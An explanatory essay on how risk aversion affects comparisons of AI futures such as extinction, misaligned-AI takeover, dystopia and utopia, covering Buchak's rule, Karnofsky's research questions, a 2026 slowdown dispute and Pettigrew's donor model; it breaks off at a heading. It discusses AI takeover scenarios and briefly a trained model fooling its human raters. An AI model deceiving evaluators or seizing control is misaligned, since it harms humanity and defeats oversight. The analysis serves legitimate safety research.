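# Risk aversion in comparing AI outcomes: extinction, lasting misery and lasting happiness

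## The futures being compared and what risk aversion means

Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a gamble with a higher average payoff. A person who would rather have $40 than a coin toss for $100 is risk-averse, because the toss is worth $50 on average. Economists mostly study it in choices about money and insurance. Some philosophers now apply it to the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a far larger gamble that could end humanity, leave it in lasting misery, or lead to a very long and happy future.

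People disagree about how likely each of these futures is, how good or bad each would be, and how much extra weight the worst ones deserve. Those who agree on the probabilities can still reach opposite recommendations if they disagree about either of the other two. Much of the debate concerns longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most urgent moral priorities. Longtermists usually compare actions by their average result across the possible futures. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats human survival as a gamble and asks how to value it even if we know the value of every possible outcome.

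Risk aversion here is an attitude of the person judging the futures. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a separate proposal, to train AI systems that are themselves risk-averse about resources.

### Extinction, paperclipping and the long futures

Public discussion often combines the bad futures into a single probability, p(doom). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), insiders use the term for their personal estimates of how likely AI is to cause doomsday or some other existential catastrophe, and no scientific method can determine the odds. "Doom" in this loose sense covers both a world with no people and a world full of people ruled by machines, so anyone who wants to rank those outcomes has to separate them first.

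Extinction is the end of humanity, with no long human future, good or bad. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in Scientific American that it counted only the death of the entire species, not catastrophe or social collapse. The team examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible. Some futures are harder to classify. Mogensen imagines one with no human bodies but billions of emulated minds, computer copies that descend from scans of human brains and have psychologies much like ours. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction.

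Paperclipping takes its name from a stock example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. The word now covers any world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals humans would not endorse, whether or not that world contains living humans. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of literal extinction, given a takeover, at around 25 per cent, and the expected share of living people who die at around half. An AI with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion (boiling the oceans, for instance). But even a very faint motive to spare people could be enough to save them, because doing so would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

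These are guesses, as the notes acknowledge. One reader commented that the chance of a takeover AI caring about humans even slightly was at most 10 to 15 per cent, whereas the notes had suggested about 85. If the reader is right, takeover would usually lead to extinction. Redwood Research thinks such moderate disagreements should rarely change what anyone does, since survivors would still be powerless and the future would still be much less good. That is fair if the only thing at stake is the loss of a good future, but it is less convincing for someone who mainly fears misery, because only living beings can be miserable.

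The future is also uncertain if AI kills everyone. Mogensen points out that human extinction may allow something else with advanced technology to emerge, and that we can predict our own values far better than its values. The outcome is therefore more uncertain if an expanding machine civilisation follows extinction than if no such civilisation does. Even without one, other animals would live and suffer on Earth until the brightening sun boils the seas in one to two billion years.

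In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a long happy future in which about ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, and the vast majority lead lives of extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment. His long miserable future has the same population and duration, but most people live in unremitting pain, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. The risk of suffering on this scale is called an s-risk. Middling futures fall between these two and are good on balance but far from the best possible. Humanity might last the full billion years with some happy lives, many mediocre ones and many bad ones, or it might last a shorter time at a higher level. A misaligned AI that left people a small, pleasant reserve would be a case of paperclipping and arguably also a middling future, at least for the people.

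The long futures get their enormous weight from lock-in, a state of the world that, once reached, persists for a very long time. Most bad political arrangements end because rulers die, officials defect or neighbours invade. A regime that relied on AI for its policing and administration might escape all of these, and a misaligned AI could pass its goals on to its successors unchanged. Ten billion people living for a billion years amounts to 10¹⁹ years of life. One century at the same population amounts to 10¹², one ten-millionth as much. So an action that shifts the probability of a long future by one in a million changes the expected total by 10¹³ years of life, ten times the total for the century.

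The same calculation works for misery as for happiness, and the two are hard to separate in practice. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021) compares a simpler set of three outcomes: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy lives, or a trillion miserable ones. The technologies that could bring about the happy lives could also bring about the miserable ones. Even safety research may help people who want to misuse a technology, because a detailed account of how it could be misused also shows them how to do it. Work that makes a long future more likely will often raise the chance of both happy and miserable futures, which leaves the question of how to weigh one against the other.

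### Expected utility, and caution that comes from values

The standard method is to give each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and to average. If an option has three possible outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its expected utility is

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃

and the best option is the one with the highest total. In what follows extinction counts as 0, the long happy future as +100 and the long miserable future as −100. The zero is a convenient marker for a future with nothing good or bad in it. The equal size of the other two numbers is a real assumption, and many people would reject it.

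The formula contains only utilities and weights, so risk aversion can enter it by changing either.

Diminishing marginal utility changes the utilities, because each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. Suppose the utility of money is its square root, and the choice is between $40 and an even chance of $100. The $40 has a utility of about 6.3, while the gamble has an expected utility of half of 10, which is 5. Taking the $40 therefore still maximises expected utility in the orthodox sense. The same can hold for futures. If value rose with the square root of the number of happy lives, a middling future with half as many happy lives as the best one would be worth about 71 per cent as much, and risking it for a chance at the best one would look much less attractive.

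How far marginal utility diminishes is disputed. Total welfare has no ceiling, since there could always be more people with good lives. Yet Mogensen notes that when a gamble can have infinitely many possible outcomes, natural extensions of the standard axioms of expected utility require a utility function that is bounded above and below. He sketches an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Someone with this utility function would be cautious when choosing among good outcomes but willing to gamble among bad ones, because once things are terrible, further deterioration lowers utility very little. They would have no special dread of the longest miserable future compared with a shorter one. So diminishing marginal utility does not by itself produce the extra concern for the very worst cases that people often have in mind when they urge caution about AI.

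### Caution that comes from the weights

Pettigrew's example of the second kind is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit one reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has an expected utility of 50, so she should go there if she maximises expected utility. Yet choosing the first seems quite reasonable. Diminishing pleasure can't explain that choice, because the example stipulates that each new species pleases her equally.

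The philosopher Lara Buchak supplied one in 2013, building on a model that the economist John Quiggin had published in 1982. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the utilities alone and lets the weight of an outcome depend on its rank as well as its probability. For three outcomes, with u₁ the worst and u₃ the best, the rule is

REU = [R(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − R(p₂ + p₃)] u₁ + [R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃)] u₂ + R(p₃) u₃

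The risk function R takes a probability and returns a number between 0 and 1. It must be continuous and strictly increasing, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1.

The terms are easiest to read from the right. The weight of the best outcome is R(p₃), the transformed chance of getting it. R(p₂ + p₃) is the transformed chance of getting at least the middle outcome, so subtracting R(p₃) leaves the middle outcome's weight. The first term inside the first bracket is the transformed chance of getting at least the worst outcome. That chance is 1, so the weight on u₁ is whatever remains after subtracting the other two weights from 1. If R(x) = x, the weights are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the rule is ordinary expected utility.

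If R(x) = x² and the three outcomes are equally likely, the worst gets a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best 1/9, whereas expected utility would give each a third. With R(x) = xᵏ, the chooser is risk-averse when k is above 1, neutral when k is 1, and inclined towards risk when k is below 1. Mogensen also writes the rule as a sum. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds each step up in value to a better outcome, multiplied by R of the probability of getting at least that far. A risk-averse chooser discounts every step that is less than certain, and discounts the unlikely ones most.

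For Sheila, R(½) = ¼, so the gamble is worth 25 species to her and she takes the certain 49. She would make the same choice with any k above about 1.03. The squared function is much more cautious than that, but it makes the worse half of an even gamble count only three times as much as the better half, and Buchak has suggested that up to about five times is reasonable.

### Are these really two different things?

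Sheila may prefer 49 birds to an even chance of 100 because she does not value 100 birds at more than twice 49, whatever the story stipulates. Orthodox decision theory gives this objection some support. As Mogensen explains, theorists on the standard reading derive a person's utilities from her choices among gambles, so they have no independent way to establish that Sheila's utility rises linearly with the number of birds while she avoids risk. Her choice would be evidence that it does not rise linearly.

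The best answer to this is a set of choices, published by Maurice Allais in 1953, that no bending of the utility function can explain. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The four options pay as follows, with payoffs that Mogensen uses in a related example.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

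Many people prefer A to B because A is certain. The same people prefer D to C because, when the chance of winning is small either way, they would rather go for the larger prize. Each preference looks sensible. But A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, and so do C and D, so those tickets cancel out of any comparison of expected utilities. On the remaining eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D.

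Preferring A to B requires 0.11 u(2) to be greater than 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), and preferring D to C requires it to be smaller. No assignment of values to the prizes can satisfy both conditions. Diminishing marginal utility is a claim about those values, so it cannot explain this pattern of preferences.

Buchak's rule can produce both the cautious choice in the first pair and the bold choice in the second with a single risk function. With R(x) = x² and utilities equal to the payoffs, A is worth 2 and B about 1.99, while C is worth about 0.024 and D is worth 0.05. The second route to caution therefore does not reduce to the first.

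Defenders of expected utility reply that regret is part of the outcome. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 100 ends up with nothing and regrets turning down a sure 2. That is worse than the plain nothing that most people who choose D will get, since they would probably have won nothing with C either. Once the table includes the regret, the two zeros are different outcomes and the contradiction disappears. The same reply works for Sheila. If missing the birds after declining a sure 49 would reduce her pleasure by more than two birds' worth, she maximizes expected utility by choosing the safe reserve. A rough test of this explanation is to ask whether someone who prefers A would still do so if she were guaranteed to forget at once that she had a choice.

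The reply is plausible for prizes and birds, but a theorist who may redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any set of choices consistent. Regret also matters much less when comparing the futures of humanity. After extinction nobody is left to feel it, and in the long futures one decision-maker's regret is negligible compared with 10¹⁹ years of life. So if regret is the only justification for avoiding risk in everyday choices, that justification doesn't apply in the cases where the stakes are largest, and anyone judging AI outcomes should go back to plain averages. Someone who still feels inclined to be cautious in those cases needs Buchak's rule or something like it.

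### Two gambles

Two worked cases show what the rule does to extinction. Both use R(x) = x².

In the first case, humanity can settle for a middling future worth +70, or take a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the long happy future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. The gamble has an expected utility of 80, so a risk-neutral chooser accepts it. Its risk-weighted utility is R(0.8) × 100 = 64, so the risk-averse chooser takes the 70. The figure of 70 already includes any diminishing value in extra happy lives, so the refusal comes from the risk weights alone.

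The second gamble adds a long miserable future. There is a 55 per cent chance of the long happy future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 25 per cent chance of lasting misery. The alternative this time is certain extinction, worth 0. The expected utility of the gamble is 55 − 25, or +30, so the risk-neutral chooser again accepts. The risk-weighted sum is

(1 − 0.75²) × (−100) + (0.75² − 0.55²) × 0 + 0.55² × 100 = −43.75 + 0 + 30.25 = −13.5

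and the risk-averse chooser prefers extinction.

| Gamble | Outcome | Utility | Probability | Weight when R(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Extinction | 0 | 20% | 36% |
| First | Long happy future | +100 | 80% | 64% |
| Second | Long miserable future | −100 | 25% | 43.75% |
| Second | Extinction | 0 | 20% | 26% |
| Second | Long happy future | +100 | 55% | 30.25% |

The chooser's attitude to risk and the value of extinction are the same in both gambles, but extinction's rank differs. In the first gamble, extinction is the worst outcome, so a risk-averse chooser gives it extra weight and tries to avoid it. In the second, lasting misery is the worst outcome and gets the extra weight, which makes extinction the safe option. "Be careful with AI" is therefore an incomplete instruction until the speaker says which outcome is worst. Pettigrew's own argument, which has four futures and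 very different probabilities, also depends on how the outcomes are ranked.

The degree of caution also matters. A chooser with k = 1.5 accepts both gambles, but one with k above roughly 1.6 rejects both and would rather humanity ended. Nobody can measure a person's attitude to risk about the fate of the species precisely enough to distinguish 1.5 from 1.6.

A risk-neutral chooser can also prefer extinction in the second case if she thinks lasting misery is more than 2.2 times as bad as lasting happiness is good. The plain average then drops below zero, so she turns the gamble down. She does this because of how bad she judges suffering to be, and she gives no special weight to bad luck. The first gamble contains no misery, so she accepts it at 80 against 70, while the chooser who follows Buchak's rule with R(x) = x² turns it down.

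## Choosing between caution and competition in AI: Karnofsky's question

Governments, AI companies and donors can usually only make one bad future less likely, and doing so often makes a different bad future more likely. To decide whether that is worth doing, they need to know how bad the two futures are relative to each other. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included this problem in his 2022 list *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*.

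Karnofsky's appendix, a *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, lists the possible outcomes of lock-in caused by advanced AI that he wanted people to compare. The list includes utopia, perhaps after a "long reflection" in which humanity works out what it values; dystopia, his word for the worst s-risks; and paperclipping. It also includes middling worlds: a huge civilisation under a world government whose leaders never thought much about general flourishing, a small utopia that a misaligned AI leaves to humans, and a world where many powers coexist or compete and none dominates.

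Karnofsky complained that most of the thinking he had seen on this stopped once people said they were "all-in" on an ethical system under which the odds of utopia (or, for some, of dystopia) are roughly all that matters, and that anyone who disagreed simply had different goals. He doubted that the vast majority would endorse this on reflection. Even if they did, he thought they should look for "compromise valuations", a single set of values for the outcomes, which people with different ethics could all gain from using.

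Suppose one donor cares only about the chance of utopia and another cares only about the chance of dystopia. A proposal would raise the chance of utopia by two percentage points and the chance of dystopia by one. The utopia donor wants to fund it and the dystopia donor wants to block it, so their spending may cancel out. If they instead fund the proposal together with safeguards that cut the chance of dystopia by two points, both get something they want. Karnofsky thought the resulting trust and coordination could be worth as much as finding good uses for very large sums of money.

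Karnofsky knew of nobody working towards a direct answer. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2022) soon attempted one in *How should we value various possible long-run outcomes relative to each other*. The post argued that the scale of the future makes happiness and misery dominate every other moral consideration, and that digital minds could probably feel pleasure at least as intense as the worst suffering. On that view, utopia is roughly as good as dystopia is bad, and a world of paperclip maximisers is bad mainly because it prevents the best futures. This is close to the all-in reasoning Karnofsky hoped to get beyond, although the post also recommends hedging between moral theories.

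Karnofsky claimed that insight into how to value paperclipping could be as useful as insight into how likely it is. Later in 2022, in a comment on Pettigrew's argument about extinction, Alejandro Ortega connected this to risk aversion, which he said bears on how we evaluate the possible results of advanced AI and therefore on AI strategy. He added that the outcomes to compare with paperclipping would include Pettigrew's long happy and long miserable futures. In Buchak's sense, however, an attitude to risk is separate from the value of the outcomes, so two people could agree about probabilities and values and still need to settle how cautious to be.

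### Misaligned AI and the wrong hands

Powerful AI could go badly because it is misaligned, or because it does what its owners want and its owners are the wrong people. Karnofsky argued that most attempts to prevent one of these outcomes make the other more likely.

A government that wants powerful AI to be "in the right hands" might help the most responsible laboratories develop it first. That speeds up development and encourages rivals to race, which leaves less time for alignment research. If the government instead urges everyone to be careful, the responsible laboratories and countries are the most likely to listen, so they fall behind those that ignore the advice. The least cautious developer can then take the lead, even if the government persuades most of the people it reaches.

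Knowing how hard alignment is would settle many of these choices. Karnofsky wrote that if we had good arguments that it is very hard and needs "heroic coordination", a great deal of money and talent could go into spreading those arguments and pushing for cooperation. If we had good arguments that it is fairly easy, the same resources could go into speeding up the countries, laboratories or people likely to use AI wisely. Some measures help either way, and he singled out information security because a stolen AI system could end up with anyone, however careful its developers were.

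At Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith led work on a spreadsheet that tried to estimate each country's odds of gaining a decisive lead in AI, how various interventions would change those odds, and what would happen if a given country led. Karnofsky said that people would have "rightly mocked" the team for relying on it as it stood for high-stakes decisions, since small modelling choices might change the results a lot. A much cruder calculation is enough to show what the choice depends on.

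### The break-even rule

Give the good future a value of 1, paperclipping a value of p and dystopia a value of d. Zero again stands for a future with nothing good or bad in it. A cautious measure, such as a delay for safety testing, does two things:

- It moves a probability of *a* from paperclipping to the good future. Each unit of probability moved gains 1 − p, so the benefit is a(1 − p).
- It moves a probability of *b* from the good future to dystopia, because someone worse may get powerful AI first. Each unit moved loses 1 − d, so the cost is b(1 − d).

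The measure raises expected utility only if

a(1 − p) > b(1 − d)

or, dividing through, if a/b is greater than (1 − d)/(1 − p).

If paperclipping is worth nothing and dystopia is as bad as the good future is good, then p = 0 and d = −1, and *a* must exceed 2b. A delay that adds one percentage point to the chance of dystopia is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of paperclipping by more than two points. If dystopia is ten times as bad as the good future is good, d = −10 and *a* must exceed 11b. If a world run by misaligned AI would still contain something of value, say p = 0.3, there is less to gain by preventing it, and the two thresholds rise to about 2.9b and 15.7b.

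The rule is too harsh because it assumes that AI in the wrong hands always leads to dystopia. A self-interested government with a monopoly on AI might run a merely mediocre world. Suppose the wrong hands have a one in ten chance of producing a dystopia worth −10, and otherwise produce a mediocre world worth 0.5. The average value is then −0.55, and with p = 0 the threshold falls from 11b to 1.55b, so much of the effect of the −10 comes from assuming that dystopia is certain.

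The rule does not include a person's overall p(doom). Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90 per cent likely but that no available measure would help has *a* equal to zero and should not give up anything for caution, while someone who thinks it is 10 per cent likely and that a pause would halve it has *a* equal to 0.05. The overall probability still limits *a*, because a measure cannot remove more risk than there is. If *b* is 0.02 and d is −10, with p = 0, then *a* has to exceed 0.22. Someone who puts the chance of paperclipping at 5 per cent could not support that measure, however effective it was.

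### Risk-weighting the rule

It would be natural to expect risk-averse people to favour more caution about misaligned AI. Under Buchak's rule they often favour less.

Suppose the good future currently has a 60 per cent chance, paperclipping 30 per cent and dystopia 10 per cent, with p = 0, d = −1 and R(x) = x². A delay would move 2.2 percentage points from paperclipping to the good future and one point from the good future to dystopia. Since 2.2 is more than twice 1, a risk-neutral chooser accepts it. The risk-averse chooser compares

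−1 + 0.90² + 0.60² = 0.170 without the delay
−1 + 0.89² + 0.612² = 0.167 with it

and turns it down. Each line starts from the worst outcome, −1, and adds the risk-weighted chances of avoiding dystopia and of reaching the good future.

For small changes the general condition, when dystopia is the worst outcome, is

a/b > 1 + [(p − d)/(1 − p)] × [R′(1 − s)/R′(g)]

Here g is the current chance of the good future, s is the current chance of dystopia, and R′ is the slope of the risk function. For a risk-neutral chooser the slope is the same everywhere, so the last bracket equals 1 and the condition reduces to the original rule. With R(x) = x² and the probabilities above, the bracket equals 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

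| Value of paperclipping (p) | Value of dystopia (d) | Smallest a/b, risk-neutral | Smallest a/b, R(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | −10 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | −10 | 15.7 | 23.1 |

The risk-averse chooser demands more in every case because the measure makes the worst outcome more likely. The starting probabilities also matter, although they cancel out of the ordinary rule. If the good future has a 20 per cent chance and paperclipping a 70 per cent chance, the threshold in the table's top row rises from 2.5 to 5.5, because the squared function heavily discounts improvements in an unlikely best case.

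The effect reverses if paperclipping is the worst outcome. Suppose paperclipping is worth 0 and AI in the wrong hands leads to a disappointing world worth 0.5. A risk-neutral chooser accepts the delay if *a* is more than half of *b*. With the original 60, 30 and 10 per cent chances, the risk-averse chooser accepts it if *a* is more than about 0.46 of *b*, so risk aversion now slightly favours caution about misaligned AI.

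### Is a world run by misaligned AI worth anything?

Many longtermists treat p as zero. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as futures of roughly zero value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similar view in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. But they argue that a superintelligence may not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably would not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

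Soares argues that complexity doesn't make a future good if nobody is there to enjoy it. In his example, an AI kills everyone and converts galaxies into elaborate puppet shows. The shows are endlessly varied and satisfy drives the AI picked up in training, but nothing experiences them. An AI that doesn't value diversity would also take resources that other civilisations could have used, so someone who wants a strange and varied future has a reason not to give it control.

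In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) challenges both parts of the argument. Consciousness may not be rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, and most theories of consciousness do not depend on anything unique to biology. An AI's goals would not be random either, since developers train these systems largely on human writing, which is full of human ideas about what matters. A conscious AI might get satisfaction from making paperclips much as a person does from owning an expensive watch.

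Barnett also questions how good an aligned future would be. Few humans are utilitarians, and he expects people who had solved alignment to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. Conscious minds would then exist mainly as a by-product of economic activity, as they would under misaligned AI. In the rule, 1 represents the value of the aligned future we would actually get. If that future is much worse than utopia, p rises even if the AI's future is no better than before.

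The weak point is the assumption that most value would be a by-product. A small group that deliberately created happy minds might produce far more value per unit of resources than an economy that created them by accident. Suppose it produced a thousand times as much. If humans devoted 1 per cent of their resources to this and misaligned AIs devoted none, the AI world would be worth only about 9 per cent as much as the human one. If the AIs devoted half of 1 per cent, it would be worth about 55 per cent as much. We know that some humans want to create happy minds but don't know whether any future AIs will, which favours a low p but does not justify setting it to zero.

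Some people would put p below zero, because misaligned AI might cause vast suffering. Others think p is probably higher than d. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI seizing control with a person or small group using AI to seize it. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for being kind and honest. A person who managed to seize power would also be more likely than most people to be vengeful or sadistic.

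Davidson also gives several reasons why AI takeover might be worse than human takeover. If an AI has taken over, at least part of its training has failed, and the failure may extend to its values. Human values vary less than AI values might, and most people want recognisable things such as friendship and pleasure. Future training may also rely more on automated tasks that reward productivity and less on examples of good conduct. A human tyrant who already has everything also has less reason to mistreat people. Davidson still leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad, but calls the work a rough research note. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter recalled that various people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

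If Davidson is right, *d* is below *p*, and caution is the better choice only if *a* is larger than *b*. If the earlier consensus is right, caution can be the better choice even when it moves slightly more probability to the wrong hands than it removes from misaligned AI.

### Are values as useful as probabilities?

Karnofsky's claim is arithmetically correct. The benefit of caution is *a* multiplied by 1 − *p*, so raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect as halving *a*. If misaligned AIs created more value than humans would, *p* would be above 1, and preventing paperclipping would do harm however likely it was. Barnett takes seriously the possibility that *p* is above 1 for total utilitarians.

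An insight is useful only if people can reach it, though, and insights about probabilities seem easier to reach than insights about how to weigh misery against happiness. Evidence can change a forecast about AI behaviour, and people can eventually check the forecast against events, but no experiment can show that a year of agony is ten times as bad as a year of bliss is good.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, because experts disagree about the probabilities too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone "with high probability" if development continues as it is now. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the risks can never be precisely zero but that the right choices can make them very small. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and comments that Amodei has to take this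 position, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology while trying to set a good example. The first forecast assumes the present course and the second assumes good choices, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they lead to very different estimates of what a modest safety measure can achieve. People also disagree on narrower questions, as Redwood Research and its reader did over whether an AI that took over would spare anyone.

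Karnofsky admitted that he could not easily describe even a hypothetical experiment that would make him confident an AI system was safe. As a deliberately naive example, he proposed training a language model to give answers that hurried human raters judge helpful, honest and harmless, then asking more careful raters to check the answers. If the careful raters agree, that is some evidence that the training did more than teach the model to fool the hurried ones, but a sufficiently capable model might fool both groups. He suggested writing down what was wrong with each proposed experiment and trying again, and said it would already be progress if optimists and pessimists could agree on an imaginary result that would change their minds.

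Some disputes about value are partly disputes about fact. For example, p depends on whether AIs would be conscious, what they would want and how intense digital pleasure could be, and researchers can study at least some of these questions. Whether humans who had solved alignment would use their resources well is a question for psychology and politics. Evidence may never settle the moral questions that remain, such as how to weigh misery against happiness. Karnofsky's compromise valuations would be most useful for these, since people can agree to act on a number without agreeing that it is true.

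### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He published a second part on 30 November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a rival company, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

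Amodei also wants Congress to limit how soon AI systems can help build their successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now bars each new frontier model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The waiting period would give people time to study a model before it helped design the next one. This time for study is the source of *a* in the rule.

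His account of *b* centres on China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, after which Chinese projects would pull ahead. He puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. On this view, *b* stays small until a delay uses up the lead and then rises steeply, so a six-week delay looks acceptable but a year-long one does not.

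The lead may shrink more slowly than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American ones closely. They learn from American models, copy proven methods and benefit from leaked ideas. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would miss six months of new material to learn from. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, *b* is smaller for any given delay than the usual argument assumes, and the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

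Qian doubts that better estimates would settle the matter. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people kept describing China as catching up. If no lead is large enough, "get ahead first" can always be used to argue against slowing down, whatever the value of *a*.

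In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how bad a Chinese lead would be. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not adequately supported his claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A slightly better model would not obviously produce military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. And if AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, it is unclear why the United States would still control it. In effect, he argues that the average value of a world in which China leads is well above that of dystopia.

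China's response could make *b* larger. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". A government that believes this has little reason to slow down. US rivals may not slow down either. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay.

Some critics think the wrong hands are American. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will entrench those companies. Such rules might make misaligned AI less likely but raise *b* by concentrating power in a regulator and a few firms. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business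 models than AI models*, suspects commercial motives, and UA.News points out that Amodei's second essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. A company's motives do not change what a delay would achieve, but they are a reason to check its estimates of *a* and *b* independently.

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while trying to lead a race to better safety standards, and that its own standards are still badly inadequate. If so, *a* is very small for a six-week delay. Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to back off from superintelligence for the foreseeable future. They expect the present course to end in extinction whoever leads, so they see very little chance of a good future for competition to protect.

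These disagreements are nearly all about *a*, *b* or the consequences of Chinese leadership. Barnett opposes a pause because of the value he places on misaligned AI and the interests of people now alive, so better forecasts about China would not answer his objection. He thinks a long delay is clearly worthwhile only for someone whose main concern is the survival of the human species. A total utilitarian may see little difference between a human and an AI civilisation. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has good reason to want alignment, but a pause would also delay medical and economic benefits to those people, so the best length of a pause is a separate problem. With p at 0.9 and d at −1, a cautious measure must move more than twenty times as much probability away from misaligned AI as it moves towards dystopia to be worthwhile.

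## A donor choosing whether to prevent or hasten extinction: Pettigrew's model

The 2026 dispute depends on quantities that nobody can measure, such as how much a six-week delay changes the chance of each future. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, avoids this problem by stipulating them. He imagines a donor who can make human extinction slightly less or slightly more likely. In this model, a donor who chooses by average value should prevent extinction, but a moderately risk-averse donor with the same values and probabilities should hasten it.

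This argument is a challenge to longtermism, and Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on it. In the first version, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), he expected the conclusion to trouble many readers, though some might welcome it, and he looked for ways to resist it. In a revised version, published in *The Monist* in 2024, he expects many readers to treat the argument as a *reductio*, a proof that one of its premises must be false because together they lead to an absurd conclusion. He calls himself agnostic about what to conclude, and says that the conclusions seem wrong to him but that he cannot find the faulty step.

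Pettigrew grants longtermists nearly all their assumptions, including a common account of what the good is and the claim that the best outcomes contain the most of it. But the donor doesn't know which outcome her donation will bring about, so she needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty as well as a ranking of outcomes. Pettigrew uses Buchak's rule instead of expected utility.

### Three options and four futures

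The donor can keep her money and leave the world as it is. She can give it to the Happy Future Fund, an imaginary charity that reduces the risk of extinction and tries to improve future lives. Or she can give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity.

Pettigrew measures the goodness of a future by the human pleasure it contains minus the human pain. One unit is a year of one person's life at the extraordinary level of wellbeing in the long happy future. Every such year adds one unit, however many there are already, so the model does not involve diminishing marginal utility.

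| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling future | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable future | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The middling future is worth as much as ten years of excellent life for ten billion people, though it could be a far longer period at a much lower level of wellbeing. Extinction has a value of 10⁴, which is the value of one last century at that lower level. The value for misery is based on the assumption that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

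The middling future gets most of the probability because it could come about in many ways. For the sake of argument, Pettigrew follows longtermists in making lasting happiness a hundred times as likely as lasting misery. They expect the great rise in average well-being over the past thousand years to continue. He notes, however, that the well-being of farm animals has fallen sharply while their numbers have grown.

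One charity lowers the probability of extinction and the other raises it by the same amount, and the other three probabilities grow or shrink in proportion. Pettigrew gives the size of the change as "one in ten thousand" in words but 1/10⁵, or one in a hundred thousand, in figures. The published version has the same mismatch. The figures must be right, because a change of one in ten thousand would produce results ten times as large as those he reports.

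### The two sums

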